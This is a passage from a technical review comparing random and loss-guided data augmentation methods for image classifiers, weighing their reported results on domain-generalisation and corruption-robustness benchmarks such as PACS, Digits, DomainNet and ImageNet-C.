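According to the bounds so far, augmented data helps more when it reaches the target domain. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, instead attribute robustness to augmented images that stay close to the original. A flat minimum is a setting of the network's parameters where the loss stays low even if the parameters change slightly. Many researchers associate flat minima with better performance on new data.

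Their argument starts from the fact that a small change δ to a picture and a small change Δ to the parameters can have the same effect on the output. To a first approximation, this happens when

$$J_\theta\,\Delta = J_x\,\delta$$

where $J_\theta$ and $J_x$ describe how strongly the output responds to each parameter and each pixel. If augmentation covers every picture within a radius $\gamma_A$ of the original, and the network fits them all perfectly, the loss is also low in a region around its parameters. Yoo and Yoon then derive a bound on the target error:

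$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{target}} < \hat{\mathcal{E}}_{\text{aug}} + \tfrac12\mathrm{Div}(\text{source},\text{target}) + \text{a complexity term}$$

The complexity term shrinks as $\gamma_A$ grows, but the divergence term compares the original source with the target, so augmentation can't change it. The divergence is largest when a simple test, such as whether a picture is a pencil drawing, separates the two domains perfectly. Half the divergence is then 1, so the bound on the error is at least 100% under any augmentation. The theory may help explain robustness to mild shifts, but it can't explain why one augmentation works better than another on sketches.

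The coverage condition also requires that every combination of small changes to the pixels be possible. Gaussian noise meets this requirement, but RandAugment with N = 2 and a fixed strength makes at most 196 versions of a picture, which can't fill any neighbourhood. The flatness theorem compares the sharpest solutions that could exist with and without augmentation, and training may not find those solutions.

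Yoo and Yoon tested five random methods by measuring how many augmented pictures fall within a given pixel distance of the original. Besides AugMix, RandAugment and DeepAugment, they included PixMix, which blends a picture with intricate images such as fractals, and StyleAug, which uses a style-transfer network to give it random textures and colours. The table combines several of their measurements:

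| Method | CIFAR-100 pictures within distance 0.5 | Error on clean CIFAR-100 | Error on corrupted CIFAR-100 | Change in PACS accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 35.2% | 59.1% | – |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 29.6% | 42.6% | +2.3 |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 25.8% | 46.6% | +3.6 |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 25.3% | 35.1% | −0.3 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 50.8% | 62.3% | −15.4 |
| StyleAug | 0% | 61.2% | 70.9% | +3.9 |

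On CIFAR-100, the three methods that produce at least some images close to the originals gave flatter minima than ordinary training on all three of the paper's measures, and lower error on corrupted images. DeepAugment and StyleAug, which produce almost no such images, did worse than ordinary training on corrupted images and on two of the three flatness measures. The pattern also holds for DeepAugment on ImageNet, where its images stay closer to the originals and it had the lowest corruption error of the five methods.

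The finer prediction, that more nearby pictures bring more robustness, has weaker support. PixMix had far fewer nearby pictures than AugMix but a lower corruption error. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment had about the same number of nearby pictures, but AugMix improved the corruption score by 0.03 points and DeepAugment by 12.7. Some of RandAugment's nearby pictures may also just be unchanged originals. About 0.6% of its CIFAR-100 pictures were within 0.01 of the original, and drawing the identity operation twice would leave 0.5% of pictures unchanged.

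Error on corrupted pictures also depends on general accuracy, not just robustness. DeepAugment and StyleAug made the networks much worse on clean pictures, so high error on corrupted ones is to be expected. From clean to corrupted pictures, error rose by 23.9 points with ordinary training, 13.0 with AugMix, 11.6 with DeepAugment and 9.7 with StyleAug. This doesn't show that StyleAug is the most robust method, because a weak classifier has less accuracy to lose. It does suggest that distant pictures harmed general recognition more than robustness.

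Of all the tests, PACS has the largest changes of style, and its results fit the theory least well. Yoo and Yoon used the easier protocol with several source domains, and StyleAug gained the most. They also measured closeness on ImageNet pictures, which resemble PACS photographs more than CIFAR's tiny pictures do. StyleAug and RandAugment had the fewest nearby pictures on ImageNet, yet they helped most on PACS. StyleAug received extra tuning, and it lost 3.7 points on OfficeHome, where only AugMix improved on ordinary training, by 0.3 points. Still, the PACS result contradicts the paper's statement that StyleAug brings no gain in robustness.

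Augmentations that stay close to the original image and augmentations that range widely can both help, but with different problems. Close ones teach the network to ignore small changes and help it stay accurate on familiar images, which matters most for mild corruptions. Images far from the original can make a distant target domain less rare in the training data, which lowers B in the density bound, but only if they resemble that domain. Random textures may do this for paintings and cartoons without helping with blurred photographs.

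Experiments that combine methods partly support this view. Adding AugMix, which makes pictures close to the originals, to DeepAugment cut the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 from 62.3% to 43.5%, so nearby pictures supplied something important that DeepAugment lacked. But AugMix alone reached 42.6%, so DeepAugment's more distant pictures added nothing on that test. DeepAugment and StyleAug don't make pictures close to the originals, yet together they brought the error down to 53.5%, compared with 59.1% for ordinary training, so nearby pictures aren't essential for improvement.

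## Head-to-head trials on digits, drawings and clip art

Zheng and colleagues tested AdvST against RandAugment and the pixel searches on three benchmarks, each time with a single source domain. On Digits, they trained LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on the first 10,000 MNIST images. On PACS and DomainNet, they took a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet and trained it further on photographs alone. They ran AdvST five times on each benchmark with different random seeds. These are the average accuracies over the target domains:

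| Method | Space of the change | Rule of choice | Digits | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | Pixels | High loss | 54.6% | 37.8% | 24.3% |
| ME-ADA | Pixels | High loss and uncertainty | 59.3% | 39.6% | 24.7% |
| RandAugment | Transformations | Random | 66.4% | 44.6% | 26.3% |
| AdvST | Transformations | Random operations, high-loss settings | 80.1% | 64.1% | 27.1% |

AdvST beat ADA by 25.5 points on Digits, 26.3 on PACS and 2.8 on DomainNet. RandAugment, which doesn't search for difficult changes, also beat ADA on all three. In these trials, coherent changes drawn at random helped more than pixel changes chosen for difficulty.

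AdvST's lead over RandAugment is harder to interpret because several differences between the methods could explain it. The lead was 13.7 points on Digits, 19.5 on PACS and only 0.8 on DomainNet. Both methods use hand-written transformations, and the most obvious difference is that AdvST picks harder settings. AdvST also has a different list of operations, trains on a pool of stored pictures and adds two terms to the training loss.

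On DomainNet, the lead is small in every target domain, from 0.4 points on clip art and sketches to 1.2 on infographics. Cugu and colleagues' method, which applies random corruptions and trains the network to attend to the same regions before and after corruption, averaged 26.9% and beat AdvST on clip art, sketches and doodles. All ten methods compared scored between 24.0% and 27.2%.

AdvST led RandAugment by 30.7 points on PACS sketches but by only 0.4 on DomainNet sketches, so the move from photographs to sketches can't by itself explain the difference. DomainNet has 345 classes to PACS's seven, and telling many similar objects apart may require details that sketches leave out. DomainNet also has far more training pictures, so augmentation may add less. Zheng and colleagues found that AdvST's advantage over ADA was largest when they trained on a small part of the PACS paintings. This fits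 the training-data explanation but is little evidence about RandAugment.

### What AdvST's ablation leaves out

Zheng and colleagues also tested the parts of AdvST-ME, the variant with ME-ADA's entropy term, on Digits. Their starting point scored 59.3%, the same as ME-ADA's pixel search. Replacing the pixel changes with transformations raised accuracy to 77.0%. From there, accuracy rose to 77.8% with only the loss term that makes features of the same class more similar, 78.8% with only the term that discourages overconfidence, and 80.0% with both. About three points of AdvST's lead over RandAugment on Digits could therefore come from training terms that would also work with random augmentation.

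They then removed one of the 12 operations at a time. Average accuracy fell in every case, but different target domains needed different operations:

| Target domain | Most important operation |
|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Contrast |
| MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds) | HSV |
| SYN (synthetic digits) | Translate |
| USPS (handwritten digits) | Scale |

Scaling helps on USPS because its digits fill more of the image than MNIST's. Removing translation hurt accuracy on SYN most but improved it on MNIST-M. RandAugment's list of transformations includes translation and contrast but not scaling or hue changes, so part of AdvST's lead may come from the transformations it uses.

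None of these tests uses AdvST's operations with randomly drawn settings. Such a test would keep the same chains, pool of pictures and training terms, and replace only the gradient ascent. It would take less computation than the experiments Zheng and colleagues ran, since it needs no search. Without it, their trials support searching over transformations instead of pixels, but they don't show how much of the lead over RandAugment comes from choosing difficult settings.

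### Why ADA and RandAugment trade places on PACS

Cho and Chunara (2025) report a different order in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*. Their RandAugment scored 71.84% on Digits, well above ADA's 54.62%, but 49.45% on PACS, slightly below ADA's 50.85%. They used AlexNet, an older and weaker network than ResNet-18, and took ADA's PACS figure from earlier work by Fan and colleagues.

The change of network is not enough to explain the reversal. Cho, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *PEER pressure*, also used AlexNet, with the same figure for ADA, and RandAugment came out ahead. The table shows average accuracy on PACS with photographs as the source domain:

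| Trial | Network | Ordinary training | ADA | RandAugment | AdvST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | ResNet-18 | – | 37.8% | 44.6% | 64.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 45.9% | 52.4% | – | 62.5% |
| Cho and Chunara | AlexNet | 46.4% | 50.9% | 49.5% | – |
| Cho and colleagues | AlexNet | 46.4% | 50.9% | 55.6% | 49.9% |
| Cho and colleagues | ResNet-18 | – | – | 53.7% | – |
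| Cho and colleagues | ViT-B/16, a transformer | 43.3% | 43.9% | 53.5% | – |

(Zhang and colleagues label their columns only by domain, but the pattern of scores suggests that the label is the source.)

Gains over ordinary training are more informative than the raw scores. Zheng and colleagues give no baseline without augmentation on PACS, but the unaugmented ResNet-18 of Cugu and colleagues averaged 33.3% on the same three target domains. Compared with that score, ADA gained 4.5 points and RandAugment gained 11.3. ADA also gained 4.5 points on AlexNet. RandAugment gained 9.2 points on AlexNet in Cho and colleagues' trial and 10.2 on the transformer, but only 3.1 in Cho and Chunara's trial. The reversal therefore comes from an unusually weak result for RandAugment, not a strong one for ADA.

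One possible cause is how the tested version of the network was chosen. Accuracy on an unseen domain goes up and down during training, so the score depends on when training stops. RandAugment scored 48.8% when Cho and colleagues selected the version that did best on held-out photographs, and 54.9% when they selected the one that did best on artificially altered photographs. ADA's 50.9% lies between the two, so this choice alone can decide which method scores higher. They also found that changing RandAugment's strength and number of operations during training improves generalisation. Either difference could account for the six-point gap between the two AlexNet trials, but the papers don't establish which one does.

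The averages also don't show how results differed between target domains. In Cho and Chunara's trial, ADA was 9.7 points better on paintings and RandAugment was 9.3 points better on sketches. On the transformer, ADA led by 5.1 points on paintings and RandAugment by 25.2 on sketches. Several of RandAugment's operations strip colour or flatten tones, which may prepare a model for black strokes on white paper. In Zheng and colleagues' trial, though, RandAugment was better on both paintings and sketches.

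AdvST's standing changes even more than ADA's. It led RandAugment by 19.5 points on ResNet-18 but scored 5.7 points below it on AlexNet. The AlexNet result is weak evidence against AdvST, because settings that suit ResNet-18 may work poorly on AlexNet. On ResNet-18, AdvST scored above 62% in two separate papers, and the best figure for RandAugment is 53.7%. If those runs are comparable, AdvST's real lead on that network is closer to 10 points than 20.

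ADA's Digits figures are the same in every paper because researchers have copied them from earlier tables. RandAugment scored 66.4% on Digits in the trial by Zheng and colleagues, then 71.8% and 74.0% in the two newer trials, and the last score cuts AdvST's lead to about six points. Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Single Domain Generalization with Model-aware Parametric Batch-wise Mixup*, repeat the ADA and RandAugment figures of Zheng and colleagues on all three benchmarks, so their tables add no independent support for that ranking. They leave out AdvST, but their own method slightly beat its published scores on Digits (81.3%) and DomainNet (27.9%) and fell almost ten points short of it on PACS (54.5%).

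### Conflicting gradients and the entropy argument

Cho and Chunara propose a reason why random augmentation achieves less than it could. Two altered copies of the same picture can have gradients that push the network's parameters in opposing directions, so learning from one copy undoes some of what the network learned from the other. They call such copies evil twins, and measure the conflict as the share of the network's d parameters for which the two gradients differ in sign:

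$$\mathrm{SD}(g_1,g_2)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(g_{1,i})\neq\operatorname{sign}(g_{2,i})\big]$$

To test the idea, they trained a network on MNIST digits turned 45 degrees clockwise. They then retrained it on digits at another angle and tested it again on the original angle:

| Difference between the two angles | Gradients with opposite signs | Accuracy at the first angle after retraining |
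|---|---|---|
| 0° | 26.1% | 98.7% |
| 30° | 30.6% | 92.1% |
| 60° | 33.7% | 53.2% |
| 90° | 34.1% | 25.2% |

The network clearly forgets, but in this experiment it was trained on one angle and then only on the other. RandAugment mixes its transformations throughout training, so each kind recurs before the network has long to forget it. The measure of conflict hardly changes between 60 and 90 degrees, while accuracy falls by more than half, so something besides the number of opposing signs must matter, such as the size of the gradients.

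Their theory goes further and predicts that random augmentation causes more conflict than loss-guided selection. It treats an altered picture as the original plus a change δ. For small changes, the new gradient is approximately

$$g_{\tau(x)} \approx g_x + M\delta$$

where M describes how the gradient responds to each pixel. If δ averages to zero, a wider spread of changes makes the two gradients less aligned on average. Cho and Chunara then argue that random selection is more diverse, and so has the wider spread.

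They measure diversity with the same entropy formula as ME-ADA, applied to the probabilities of choosing each transformation. For n transformations, the entropy reaches its maximum of log n only when all are equally likely. Any rule that favours difficult transformations therefore has lower entropy than a uniform draw from the same list. This is correct, but it doesn't show that random augmentation produces more varied pictures.

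Entropy doesn't measure how different the transformations are. A uniform draw from rotations of one, two, three and four degrees has an entropy of log 4 (1.39). A uniform draw from two options, inverting the colours and turning the picture by 30 degrees, has an entropy of only 0.69 but gives the network much more to learn from. The argument also holds only if both methods use the same finite list, which Cho and Chunara acknowledge as a limitation. AdvST adjusts continuous settings, and ADA can make pictures that no list of standard operations can produce.

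Even with a shared list, a training run can be diverse overall when entropy is low at each step. Suppose a search picks the most damaging of 100 sequences in each round, and the choice differs in each of 100 rounds. The entropy is zero in every round, but over the run all 100 sequences appear equally often, as they would under random selection. Volpi and Murino's search builds its list of hard sequences in roughly this way.

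Entropy is also only weakly linked to the size of the changes. A rule that always rotates pictures by 90 degrees has zero entropy but changes almost every pixel. Cho and Chunara assume that loss-guided changes stay closer to the original, which is often true of ADA but not of a search that favours strong transformations.

Measurements in the PEER paper also go against the prediction. Cho and colleagues measured the variance of target-domain accuracy during training. On PACS, it was 4.0 with RandAugment, compared with 5.3 with PDEN and 7.5 with L2D, two methods that learn their augmentations. On Digits, it was 1.5 with RandAugment, 3.0 with PDEN and 3.4 with L2D. If this variation is a sign of forgetting, as they suggest, models trained with random augmentation forget less than models trained with these two learned methods.

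### Averaging the weights

The remedy that Cho and Chunara propose works better than their comparison of the two selection rules. They save a snapshot of the network's parameters, train for a while, and find the 80% of parameters that have changed most since the snapshot. Each of these moves halfway back towards its old value:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \frac{\theta_i+\theta_i^{\text{old}}}{2}$$

For example, a parameter that has risen from 0.50 to 0.90 goes back to 0.70. The other 20% keep their new values. This improved RandAugment on PACS, Digits, OfficeHome and VLCS, a benchmark that combines four collections of photographs:

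| Training method | PACS | Digits | OfficeHome | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.39% | 49.29% | 53.90% | 76.87% |
| RandAugment | 49.45% | 71.84% | 50.01% | 72.44% |
| RandAugment with weight averaging | 58.38% | 78.92% | 59.46% | 78.17% |

Without parameter averaging, RandAugment did worse than ordinary training on OfficeHome and VLCS, so random transformations can hurt under some shifts. Averaging only the parameters that changed most seems to help only a little more than averaging all of them. The PACS and Digits headings in the paper's table appear to be swapped. With the headings corrected, averaging all the parameters scores 57.01% on PACS and 77.82% on Digits, only slightly less than the selective version.

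Cho and Chunara also tried storing altered pictures and training on them again later. This raised RandAugment's accuracy to 52.23% on PACS and 73.67% on Digits, but they had to keep more than half of the altered pictures to get the stronger results. Weight averaging needs only one extra copy of the parameters.

An improvement from averaging doesn't prove that forgetting was the problem, because averaging often helps networks generalise whether or not the training data has conflicting augmentations. PEER, which combines RandAugment with a more elaborate form of averaging, offers a better test. It uses two copies of the same network:

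1. Train one copy, the proxy, on original pictures and on RandAugment's versions of them.
2. Use an extra loss to keep the proxy's features for an altered picture similar to the other copy's features for the original.
3. Every ten epochs, save the proxy's parameters and set the other copy to the average of all the saved versions.
4. Draw new settings for RandAugment and continue. The averaged copy is the final classifier.

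Cho and colleagues removed the components in turn, using AlexNet for PACS and a small convolutional network for Digits:

| Version | PACS | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| PEER without augmentation | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| RandAugment alone | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| RandAugment with averaging only | 53.5% | 80.7% |
| RandAugment with feature matching only | 55.3% | 74.5% |
| Full PEER | 59.4% | 81.1% |

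On Digits, PEER added 1.4 points without augmentation and 7.1 with it. This difference gives reasonable support to the forgetting account, in which averaging repairs damage caused by conflicting augmentations. On PACS, PEER added 2.9 points without augmentation and 3.8 with it. Most of the benefit there didn't depend on augmentation, so the PACS results give the account little support.

With a ResNet-18, PEER reached 63.9% on PACS, close to the 64.1% AdvST reached in Zheng and colleagues' trial. PEER's developers tuned its settings on the target-domain test data, which probably inflates the main results. But when they selected the AlexNet version using only held-out photographs, it scored 57.5%, compared with 48.8% for RandAugment alone.

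Random selection can catch up with AdvST when the training method improves. But none of these trials adds the same averaging to AdvST, so the search may still be useful. AdvST also benefits from changes in training. Zhang and colleagues' optimiser raised its score from 62.5% to 65.1% with photographs as the source, and from 27.2% to 28.2% on DomainNet. The DomainNet gain is larger than AdvST's original lead over RandAugment.

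### Random geometry against worst-case geometry

Xiao and colleagues come closer to a direct test of selection, because they compare random and worst-case geometric changes within the same training method. They trained AlexNet under the easier PACS protocol, with three source domains, and averaged three runs:

| Colour changes | Geometric changes | Accuracy on sketches | Average over four targets |
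|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 66.98% | 75.46% |
| None | Worst-case | 69.66% | 76.21% |
| Random | None | 71.44% | 76.37% |
| Random | Random | 69.08% | 76.48% |
| Random | Worst-case | 72.36% | 77.44% |

Worst-case selection added 0.75 points on average without colour changes and 0.96 with them. Most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose by 2.7 and 3.3 points respectively. Accuracy on photographs fell slightly in both cases. These differences are small for three runs, though the two comparisons agree in direction.

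Random geometric changes include flips and have fixed maximum strengths, while the network that makes the worst-case changes can also scale a picture and combine several movements freely. Some of the one-point gain could come from this wider range of changes. In domain adaptation, where training can also use unlabelled pictures from the target domain, the two combinations with random colour changes were practically equal, at 92.15% and 92.28%. Worst-case changes may help less when training already includes pictures in the target style.

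Heidari and Guo provide another estimate on Digits, using a different kind of augmentation. Their method mixes the features of five source pictures to make a new training example. A sixth picture, the query, guides which features come from which source picture. The method makes the query difficult by altering its pixels in five steps of gradient ascent on the classifier's loss, adding random noise at each step.

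The full method scored 81.3%. It scored 79.2% without the altered queries and 51.7% without training on any mixtures. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the mixtures, and making the queries difficult added about two points. Accuracy fell to 69.7% when Heidari and Guo removed a loss that trains the mixing network to produce examples the classifier gets right. This loss favours easier examples, yet removing it lowered accuracy far more than removing the search for hard queries. The loss may help by keeping the mixtures recognisable.

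### Wide random changes with extreme ones rejected

Stronger random transformations could reach more distant domains, but they also destroy more pictures. In *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues (2023) widened the range of strengths in TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation at a random strength. To limit the damage, their method chooses for each picture between a mild version, with only a crop, a flip and a slight colour change, and one with a strong transformation added.

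The choice uses two classifiers. One is the network in training, $f_\theta$, and the other, $f_{\bar\theta}$, is a moving average of its past parameters. The method gives each version of the picture a score

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,\ell(f_\theta(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\,\ell(f_{\bar\theta}(\tilde x),y)$$

and keeps the strong version if it scores at least as high as the mild one. This favours pictures that are hard for the current network but that the steadier average still recognises, so it combines selection for difficulty with a check on the label.

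For example, suppose both losses are 0.2 on the mild version, which gives it a score of 0 when λ is 0.5. A solarized version with losses of 1.5 and 0.6 scores 0.45, so the method keeps it. An unrecognisable version with losses of 2.0 and 2.4 scores −0.2, so the method keeps the mild one instead. The choice depends heavily on λ. At 0.2, the method would accept the unrecognisable version, and at 0.8 it would reject even the solarized one. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tried all three values of λ and chose among them using held-out pictures from the source domains.

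They used ResNet-50, trained on all domains but one and averaged three runs. The last column also includes VLCS and a set of wildlife photographs:

| Training method | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 67.6% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| RandAugment | 86.1% | 67.8% | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| TrivialAugment | 85.5% | 68.0% | 43.8% | 64.7% |
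| TrivialAugment with wider ranges | 85.6% | 68.9% | 43.7% | 65.0% |
| Wider ranges with rejection | 86.1% | 68.3% | 43.8% | 65.2% |
| The same, using the averaged network to classify | 88.4% | 70.4% | 46.4% | 67.0% |

Rejection added only 0.2 points to the average and lowered accuracy on OfficeHome. It helped more on new pictures from the source domains, where the wider ranges had reduced average accuracy from 84.4% to 84.0% and rejection raised it to 84.5%. However, a poor selection rule can reduce accuracy below that of ordinary training. This happened on PACS, where accuracy fell to 81.8% when Aminbeidokhti and colleagues measured difficulty by how badly a separate network recognised the picture's domain and used the current classifier to check the label.

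The largest improvement, 1.8 points, came from using the averaged network as the final classifier. The main comparison doesn't include an averaged network trained without rejection, so this gain isn't evidence that rejecting extreme pictures helps. Averaging also gave the only clear improvement on DomainNet, where neither random augmentation nor rejection did better than ordinary training.

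## Comparisons on ImageNet and its robustness test sets

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, far more than PACS or Digits. It also has separate test sets for corruptions, renditions and naturally hard photographs, which make it easier to tell which kinds of shift an augmentation helps with.

### Corruptions

AugMix is a standard random method for corruptions. It draws on AutoAugment's operations but leaves out those that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as brightness and contrast changes. Besides mixing three random chains of operations, it adds a consistency loss to training. The network makes one prediction for the original picture and one for each of two altered copies, and the loss grows as the three predictions $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ move apart:

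$$\mathrm{JS}(p_1,p_2,p_3)=\frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\Vert\,M),\qquad M=\frac{p_1+p_2+p_3}{3}$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.9 on one copy and 0.3 on the other. The consistency loss is then 0.19. AugMax keeps this loss but searches for hard mixing weights. Wang and colleagues usually multiply the loss by 10, which would make it 1.9 here, more than the ordinary loss of 1.2 on the worse copy. RandAugment has no consistency loss, so comparing it with AugMix reflects the difference in training loss as well as in augmentation.

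The table gives average accuracy on corrupted images. ResNeXt-29 is a fairly small network, like ResNet-18, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Test set | Network | Flips and shifts only | AugMix | AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNeXt-29 | 71.7% | 89.1% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNeXt-29 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 68.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | ResNet-18 | 23.9% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
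| ImageNet-C | ResNet-18 | 30.9% | 34.6% | 35.0% |

Random mixing brought most of the improvement on every test set. AugMax's results also include a new normalisation layer, DuBIN, so its extra gain isn't all due to harder augmentations. Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network. DuBIN rescales half of them using separate averages for original and altered pictures, and the other half using averages from each picture, which makes the network less sensitive to colour and style. This could help against corruptions with any augmentation.

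Wang and colleagues therefore also trained AugMix with the same normalisation as AugMax. They used WRN-40-2, another small network, and averaged three runs:

| Normalisation | Test set | AugMix | AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averages only | CIFAR-10-C | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| Separate averages only | CIFAR-100-C | 64.1% | 65.1% |
| DuBIN | CIFAR-10-C | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| DuBIN | CIFAR-100-C | 65.0% | 66.4% |

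With the same normalisation, searching for hard mixtures added between 0.5 and 1.3 points. The smallest of these gains is within the variation between runs, but the other three are probably real. Raising the weight of the consistency loss from 1 to 10 had a larger effect, improving AugMax with DuBIN from 88.9% to 90.7% on CIFAR-10-C.

AugMax leads AugMix by only 0.4 points on ImageNet-C, where there is no result for AugMix with DuBIN. Adding DuBIN to AugMix improved it by 0.7 and 0.5 points on the two CIFAR test sets, so AugMax's ImageNet-C lead may come entirely from DuBIN rather than from the difficulty of its augmentations.

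Wang and colleagues also varied which parts of the augmentation the search controls. These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Chosen to be hard | Clean pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation beyond flips and shifts | 78.0% | 48.5% |
| Nothing (AugMix) | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Mixing weights (AugMax) | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| Strengths of the operations | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| Strengths and mixing weights | 56.6% | 38.7% |
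| Individual pixels | 60.9% | 47.7% |
| Individual pixels, with AugMix pictures added | 61.7% | 51.4% |

Compared with AugMix, choosing the strengths of the operations to be hard for the model lowered accuracy by almost six points on both clean and corrupted images. This seems to have harmed recognition in general and left sensitivity to corruption about the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that diversity and hardness are complementary, but the table supports the narrower conclusion that a small amount of selection for hardness can help if the operations and their strengths stay random.

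AugMax had a larger advantage on a worst-case test. For each CIFAR-10 picture, Wang and colleagues tried ten spatial changes and kept the most damaging one. ResNeXt-29 scored 30.3% with ordinary training, 54.3% with AugMix and 63.2% with AugMax. The 8.9-point lead over AugMix is about three times the lead on CIFAR-10-C. This fits the theory that worst-case training is most useful when the test is also a worst case, though AugMax again had the benefit of DuBIN.

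Training on noise can help with other corruptions. Adversarial noise training (ANT) adds Gaussian noise and learns the settings that make it hard for the classifier. On Tiny ImageNet-C with the noise corruptions removed, it scored 35.3%, compared with 24.4% for ordinary training and 37.6% for AugMix. This comparison doesn't include training with ordinary random noise, so it doesn't show whether learning the settings made a difference.

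Two other random methods use more elaborate distortions. PixMix blends its fractals into the training pictures by repeatedly adding or multiplying the two. DeepAugment randomly alters two image-to-image networks, one built to compress pictures and the other to sharpen them, and uses each to make a distorted copy of the dataset. The classifier trains on both copies together with the originals.

Adding DeepAugment to AugMix raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 34.6% to 45.8%. Replacing AugMix with AugMax in that combination raised it to 46.6%. Results on ImageNet-C often appear as mean corruption error (mCE) instead, which divides a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet and averages the 15 ratios:

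$$\mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the error on corruption c at severity s. Lower scores are better, and a score of 100% matches AlexNet. Ordinary training scored 87.5%, AugMix 83.1%, AugMax 82.6%, DeepAugment with AugMix 69.3%, and DeepAugment with AugMax 68.5%. By this measure too, the choice of random distortions mattered much more than the search.

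### How closely training resembles the test

Training pictures can resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C even when the augmentation leaves out the operations that appear there. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this resemblance by representing each image transformation as a point in a feature space. Their measure, the Minimal Sample Distance, is the distance from a corruption to the nearest of many sampled augmentations. This distance can be small for a broad random method even if only a few of its pictures resemble the corruption.

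Closer resemblance between the training augmentations and the test corruptions correlated strongly with better performance. When Mintun and colleagues tested recent augmentation methods on corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, robustness fell significantly. A high score on ImageNet-C can therefore reflect a chance similarity between the augmentations and its corruptions, even if the researchers followed the rule against training on those corruptions.

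This also limits what a search for high loss can achieve. The classifier's loss shows which changes are hard for it now, but not which resemble an unseen test set. If its loss is higher on solarized images than on blurred ones, the search will favour solarizing, even if the target domain is full of blurred images.

### Renditions and gains that don't carry over

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether methods that help with corruptions also help with drawings, toys and other renditions. They used a ResNet-50, except in the last row:

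| Training | Error on ordinary pictures | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Random speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| Worst-case pixel changes | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary, with the larger ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% |

Two random methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, cut the error on renditions by 5.0 and 6.1 points, and by 10.7 when combined. The combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains, so the two methods probably correct different weaknesses. The only worst-case method in the comparison changes pixels, and it increased the error on renditions. It had the smallest gap between that error and the error on ordinary pictures, but only because the latter had tripled.

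Hendrycks and colleagues showed that artificial augmentation could help with at least one natural shift. These results were important in 2020 because some researchers doubted that such augmentation could help with any.

The gains didn't extend to every shift. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from pictures of North American storefronts. Error rose from 27.2% on new North American pictures to 56.7% on French ones. On the French pictures, AugMix reduced the error slightly, to 55.4%, while DeepAugment and style transfer increased it to 59.1% and 59.3%.

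They found a similar limit when they changed the size, visibility and viewpoint of clothes in photographs. AugMix raised the average score on the changed pictures from 55.1 to 57.3, but it also raised the score on familiar pictures from 77.6 to 80.4. The network got better at recognising clothes in general, and the gap between familiar and changed pictures did not shrink.

### Adding generated pictures to ImageNet-100

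Du and colleagues compared generated pictures with random augmentation on 100 ImageNet classes. They trained a ResNet-34 and, in the main comparison, added 100,000 pictures from each method to the original photographs. A set of this kind has roughly 130,000 photographs, so the additions nearly doubled it. They also ran RandAugment and AugMix in the usual way, altering the original photographs during training without adding any:

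| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs alone | 87.28% | 8.69% | 77.80% |
| RandAugment during training | 87.56% | 11.07% | 79.20% |
| AugMix during training | 87.22% | 9.39% | 77.80% |
| 100,000 RandAugment pictures added | 88.10% | 11.39% | 78.90% |
| 100,000 AutoAugment pictures added | 88.00% | 10.85% | 79.70% |
| 100,000 AugMix pictures added | 87.74% | 10.96% | 79.20% |
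| 100,000 DeepAugment pictures added | 86.86% | 10.79% | 78.30% |
| 100,000 pictures from a generic prompt added | 87.74% | 11.18% | 79.20% |
| 100,000 Dream-ID pictures added | 88.46% | 12.13% | 80.40% |

Training on pictures generated from the generic prompt "A high-quality photo of a [class name]" worked about as well as RandAugment, so using a generator brought no clear advantage by itself. Dream-ID, which generates variations on typical training pictures, did better on all three tests.

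The differences are small, though. Dream-ID's lead over the added RandAugment pictures is about 14 of the 1,852 ImageNet-A test pictures for these classes and 15 of the 1,000 ImageNetV2 pictures. Du and colleagues report a variation of 0.1 points between training runs, but this doesn't include the uncertainty from having so few test pictures.

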